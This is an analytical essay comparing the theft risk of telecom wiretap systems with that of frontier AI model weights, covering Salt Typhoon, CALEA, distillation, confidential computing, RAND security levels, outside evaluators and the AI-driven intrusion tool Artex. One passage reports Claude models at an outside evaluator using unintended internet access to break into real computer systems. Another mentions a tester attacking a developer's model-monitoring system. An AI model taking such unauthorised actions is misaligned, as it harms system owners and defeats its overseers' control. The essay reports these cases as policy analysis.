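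How much of a model's value distillation can supply also depends on governments and developers. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, published an argument for government action to stop distilled abilities from reaching the Chinese military. If such action succeeded, distillation would supply less of the value of American models, and stealing the weights would become more attractive. The same happens when a developer keeps its most capable model from the public, because outsiders then have no answers to distil. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", Broadband Breakfast reported. A government that believed this and wanted to get ahead would need a better method than distillation.

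A state with a strong AI industry may gain more from algorithmic insights than from weights, since it has the processors and engineers to use them. A state without such an industry can download for free the open models that Chinese companies publish, including any abilities those models gained by distillation. States therefore have the strongest incentive to steal the weights of unreleased models, especially those with abilities that no open model has and that the thief could not soon reproduce.

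## How each target is defended and whether it can be made smaller

The owner of a target can guard it better or keep less of what a thief would want. An American carrier has limited freedom to keep less, because CALEA requires it to have an intercept platform ready for government agencies, and it cannot switch the platform off even if foreign hackers target it. A frontier developer decides how many copies of its weights exist, where they are and who can reach them. It could keep a model on one guarded machine and let nobody use it, but then it could not sell access to the model.

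### The case against mandated access

In July 2015 fifteen cryptographers and security researchers published *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). American and British officials wanted a guarantee that investigators with a court order could read encrypted data, which the researchers called exceptional access. Several of the researchers had opposed a similar plan in 1997.

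"Keys Under Doormats" argues that exceptional access requires somebody to keep a key or credential that opens the data. That rules out forward secrecy, which mobile networks already lack, because investigators want to read old messages too. Exceptional access also makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let investigators decrypt them with two half-keys held by separate agencies. A year later Matt Blaze, who went on to co-write the paper, found a way for users to keep the encryption and defeat the government's access.

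The researchers' third objection is that the credentials are a target for thieves, because anyone who holds them can open everything. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable credentials offline or split them among several people, but both precautions are impractical when investigators want answers quickly and at any hour.

Law enforcement officials reply that a court order is worthless if nobody can carry it out. James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained in October 2014 that investigators often had the legal authority to intercept communications but lacked the technical ability. In 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, argued that companies already keep this kind of access for their own purposes, such as managing security keys centrally, sending out software updates and helping customers who have forgotten a password. He reasoned that if companies can do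 this safely, they can also provide access when a judge orders it.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior British intelligence officials, suggested in 2018 that a messaging company could secretly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation, so nobody would need a master key. But the company would need an intercept platform that could add a listener to any conversation, and a target list recording which conversations had one.

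The two sides disagree mainly about whether a company can protect access that outsiders use every day as well as it protects a secret it rarely uses. Rosenstein's comparison has looked weaker since 2023, when Microsoft discovered that hackers had one of its signing keys. Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to guard that key and still cannot explain how it was stolen.

### What Salt Typhoon adds to the debate

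In *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024), Schneier, another of the fifteen, treated the first reports of Salt Typhoon as another case of the "wrong" eavesdroppers going after mandated access. He wrote that the technology "cannot differentiate between good guys and bad guys". At the time, the press had reported only that the hackers might have reached the wiretap systems. The FBI and CISA later confirmed that the hackers had copied some of the material investigators had sought under court orders.

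That is good evidence that a state will take what a carrier gathers for the authorities, but not that the mandate let the hackers in. As far as is publicly known, the hackers relied largely on valid logins and trusted connections, which would also have worked at a carrier with no intercept platform. They also took call records, which carriers would keep for billing even if CALEA did not exist.

Target lists don't depend on CALEA either. The act exempts services such as email, yet Google kept a database of thousands of surveillance orders, which hackers broke into. Any company that carries out court orders has to keep track of them, so a government could get rid of these lists only by giving up court-ordered surveillance.

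The Athens wiretapping supports *Keys Under Doormats* better. The intruders used wiretapping functions that came with an Ericsson upgrade, so Vodafone was at risk from a built-in capability it wasn't using.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026), the FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks, but later that year it rescinded the ruling in favour of voluntary agreements with them. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the ruling "neither lawful nor effective".

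### Deleting call records sooner

A carrier that deletes call records sooner has fewer to lose. The AT&T thieves copied files in April 2024, mostly of calls and texts from May to October 2022. If AT&T had deleted everything older than 18 months from that workspace, they would have found at most 19 of the 185 days they took. (This assumes that AT&T would not have put newer records in the same place.)

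Shorter retention limits what an intruder can copy at once, but it protects less against one who stays in the network and copies each new day's records before the carrier deletes them. In one case Salt Typhoon kept its access for more than three years.

| Carrier keeps records for | A thief who copies once gets | An intruder who stays three years gets |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 60 months |
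| 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 37 months |

Cutting retention from 24 months to six reduces the single theft by 75% and the long one by only 30%.

Deleting call records sooner would mostly hurt investigators, who often use them long after a crime to find out whom a suspect knew before it. Carriers also need records to settle billing disputes and detect fraud. Governments have therefore tended to require longer retention. In 1986 the FCC extended the minimum for billing records of toll calls from six months to 18, at the Justice Department's request. A 2006 European Union directive made member states require at least six months, until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2014. Rules like these enlarge the target much as CALEA does, though they get less attention.

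A carrier can also shorten its intercept target list by moving expired wiretaps off the live system. Suppose it carries out 1,000 taps a year, each lasting 30 days. On an average day only about 82 are running:

1,000 × 30 / 365 ≈ 82.

If the carrier keeps five years of certifications in the same system, an intruder finds 5,000 entries instead of 82. The carrier can't destroy the old certifications because it needs them to show that each tap was lawful, and missing records badly hampered investigators in the Athens case. It can keep the old ones offline, but the 82 left in the system are the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to see.

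### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the phones at each end of a conversation have the keys, so neither the carrier nor an intruder in its network can read the messages passing through it.

In December 2024, while the hackers were still in the carriers' networks, Jeff Greene of CISA told reporters that "encryption is your friend". CISA then advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI still wanted providers to be able to decrypt messages when a court orders it. At Greene's briefing, an FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that allows this.

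A lawful wiretap on an encrypted conversation also produces nothing readable, so investigators have to find an informant, seize the phone or infect it with spyware. Each takes more effort than a wiretap, and some investigations will fail.

Even when messages are encrypted, the carrier knows which cell a phone is using and how much data it sends. The messaging company may know who talks to whom, although it can choose to keep very little. When a US grand jury demanded an account's records from the makers of the Signal app in 2016, they could supply only the dates the user had joined and last connected. Encryption also doesn't shorten the list of intercept targets, because a foreign agent whose line is tapped is on the list whether or not the FBI can read the messages.

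### Fewer copies of the weights

In the earlier example, an attacker with a 10% chance of breaking into each of five places had a 41% chance of getting the weights. If the developer keeps the weights in only two places, the chance falls to 19%. But the developer then gives up computing capacity and a backup in case a data center fails, and customers on other continents wait slightly longer for answers. The developer still has to run at least one complete copy.

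AI developers have been making model weights a larger target. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to defend, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

A developer can keep its most capable model off public servers, which avoids the thousands of copies that serving customers can require. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has a model, known only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it intends to use only internally. But keeping a model internal gives thieves more reason to steal it, since outsiders cannot train their own models on its outputs.

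Restricting who may use a model protects against misuse by customers, but it does not always limit where the weights are stored and could be stolen. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, yet rud.is reports that Fable 5, the public model, has identical weights and broader filters. If so, a thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

### Isolated networks and encrypted processors

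If the machines that hold the weights are not connected to other networks, a thief has to get inside the building, recruit someone who works there or tamper with something the developer brings in. This isolation also hinders the developer's work, because researchers change their code many times a day and have to transfer each change to the isolated machines, along with software updates and training data. Each transfer is an opportunity for an attacker who has compromised a supplier.

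Isolation works better for an internal model than for a public one, because a server that answers customers has to be connected to them. Rinberg and colleagues showed that an attacker can use those answers to slowly smuggle out stolen weights.

Confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected part of the processor, works on public servers too. It appears to slow models only modestly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on one of Nvidia's H100 processors and found that the protection slowed them by less than 7% for most typical requests and barely slowed the largest model. They used a single processor, whereas a frontier model needs several working together.

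Much of the security then depends on a decryption key. A common type is 32 bytes long, so the developer can keep it in the kind of tamper-resistant device that carriers use for subscriber keys. A thief who copies terabytes of encrypted files without the key can't read them. But the device has to release the key to any server that proves it is running approved software, so the people who approve the software become very attractive targets. Someone who tricked or bribed them into approving a malicious program could get the key without breaking the encryption.

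The protection is also weaker against people with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and other universities published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from the protected parts of recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Remote hackers lack the physical access it requires, but data center employees have it, as does a state that can send its officers into a data center on its own territory.

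### The security ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. Reuters said in a report carried by Daily Sabah that it could not independently verify this. A developer would need SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading states.

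Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, rated them slightly lower. She told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow model development. She also thought the companies would need classified threat assessments and expertise from the government. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

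Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, according to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*. Anthropic also said that it keeps some security information private to avoid helping attackers, and Gupta reports that it pointed to large investments in protecting its weights. The objection about access is reasonable because an outsider who can't inspect a company's systems may miss both good defences and bad mistakes. The distinction between "at" and "just below" SL3 is therefore not very reliable.

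However, Anthropic had already acknowledged limits to its protection against states in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. rud.is reports that an appendix on weight security says the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer currently met the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. It is unlikely to know its competitors' security in detail, but none of them appears to have claimed otherwise.

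These limits fit the reported rating of "just below SL3". SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates, so an outsider would give Anthropic about that rating if it can stop criminal groups but not some insiders. The company recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. As Mowshowitz describes it, developers should prevent any significant increase in catastrophic risk from stolen weights, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

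According to rud.is, the appendix lists ten controls. Besides limits on outgoing data and two-person approval, they include running only approved programs, dividing the network into separate parts, and requiring cloud administrators to prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but removed the caveats from the public version without identifying the six controls. It had good reason to do this, because the caveats would help an attacker, but readers can't tell whether they are small exceptions or large gaps. AT&T and Verizon left outsiders with a similar problem when they withheld Mandiant's reports.

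The companies are also hiring people who know how intelligence services work. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Such staff may be especially useful against attempts to bribe or recruit employees, which the technical controls only partly address.

### Outside evaluators

Experts urge AI developers to reduce the number of people with access, but Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit some outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators to check its models and safety practices. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A critic could fairly ask whether this repeats the problem with CALEA by giving outsiders a permanent way in that a state could also use.

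Giving evaluators access to AI models would create risks similar to those of phone intercept systems. Evaluators would have standing accounts on sensitive systems, and their employers' security might be worse than the developer's. Their notes would also be worth stealing, because a record of which safeguards failed, and how, would help anyone planning to attack a model, just as a list of intercept targets helps anyone running spies.

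The differences favour the developer. Subscribers must not notice a wiretap, but a developer can watch everything an evaluator does, limit the evaluator to certain machines and end the access if something looks wrong. Because the pledges are voluntary, the developer can also redesign the access after a mistake without asking Congress. If a law required developers to admit evaluators on the government's terms, they would lose some of this freedom and their position would be more like that of carriers.

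Whether evaluators get the weights matters a great deal. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its employees. That level of access need not include the weights, since Anthropic's own employees need a second person's approval to reach them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that evaluators should have access to developers' internal systems to assess models' capabilities and safety measures, according to Daily Sabah, but that statement doesn't commit Anthropic to sharing the weights either.

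Evaluators can do most of their work without a model's weights. They can test an unreleased model through an interface and read logs and internal test results. For tests that do need the weights, such as finding out whether a model's refusals survive further training, they can work on the developer's secured machines, as its own researchers can.

In the earlier example, a state that targeted everyone with access at once had a 72% chance of compromising at least two of 50 people during a campaign. Adding ten evaluators would raise that chance to 81% if they had the same access to the weights, but wouldn't change it if they had none.

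Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator gave Claude models internet access, which they used to break into real computer systems. Nobody stole any weights, but the incidents show that a developer depends on its evaluators' technical competence.

Evaluators can also find weaknesses before a state does. Early in 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models. According to rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. For evaluators who can't copy the weights, this benefit probably outweighs the added risk of theft.

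### Artex and the falling cost of an attack

RAND estimated attackers' budgets in 2024, before AI tools could do much of an intruder's work. Artex, now the best-known such tool, uses language models to carry out most stages of an intrusion. Citing the New York Times, the Indian news agency IANS reports that a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their defences, and that hackers then adapted it. He withdrew it in October, but copies were already circulating.

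On 13 November the FBI warned in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that attackers had used Artex against governments, banks, telecommunications companies and many others since at least August. In some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said that people with minimal technical expertise could use Artex to attack several organisations at once. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states were using it.

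Microsoft said on 25 November that Salt Typhoon was among the groups that had used Artex, according to IANS. Five days later CISA said it had responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, but did not name a victim or a country. On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials were increasingly confident that hackers linked to China had used Artex to help them break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The CIA system was unclassified, and it is unclear how serious the breaches were. China denied involvement. Gulf News points out that the FBI's alert had not connected Artex with those breaches.

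This doesn't show that a beginner with Artex could steal a frontier model. Microsoft said that the tool's speed depends on how well the target is defended, so a fast intrusion at an agency with neglected systems is a poor guide to how it would perform against a target at SL3. Salt Typhoon ran its largest known campaign without Artex. For a group like that, the tool mainly allows the same number of people to attack more carriers and suppliers.

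Cheaper attacks can still change which thefts are worth attempting. In the earlier example, a state that already got 90% of a model's value through distillation could expect to gain $6 million from a theft, too little to justify a $10 million operation. If AI tools halved the cost to $5 million, the expected gain would exceed the cost.

They also affect some defences more than others. An intruder who gained privileged access after three hours and had a 1 Gbit/s connection could have a copy of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 in little more than five hours, possibly before the morning shift arrived. A strict limit on outgoing data, if it holds, still stretches the copying to days, however capable the intruding software is. A carrier's intercept target list is too small for such a limit to delay its copying, so the carrier has to stop the intruder within the first three hours.
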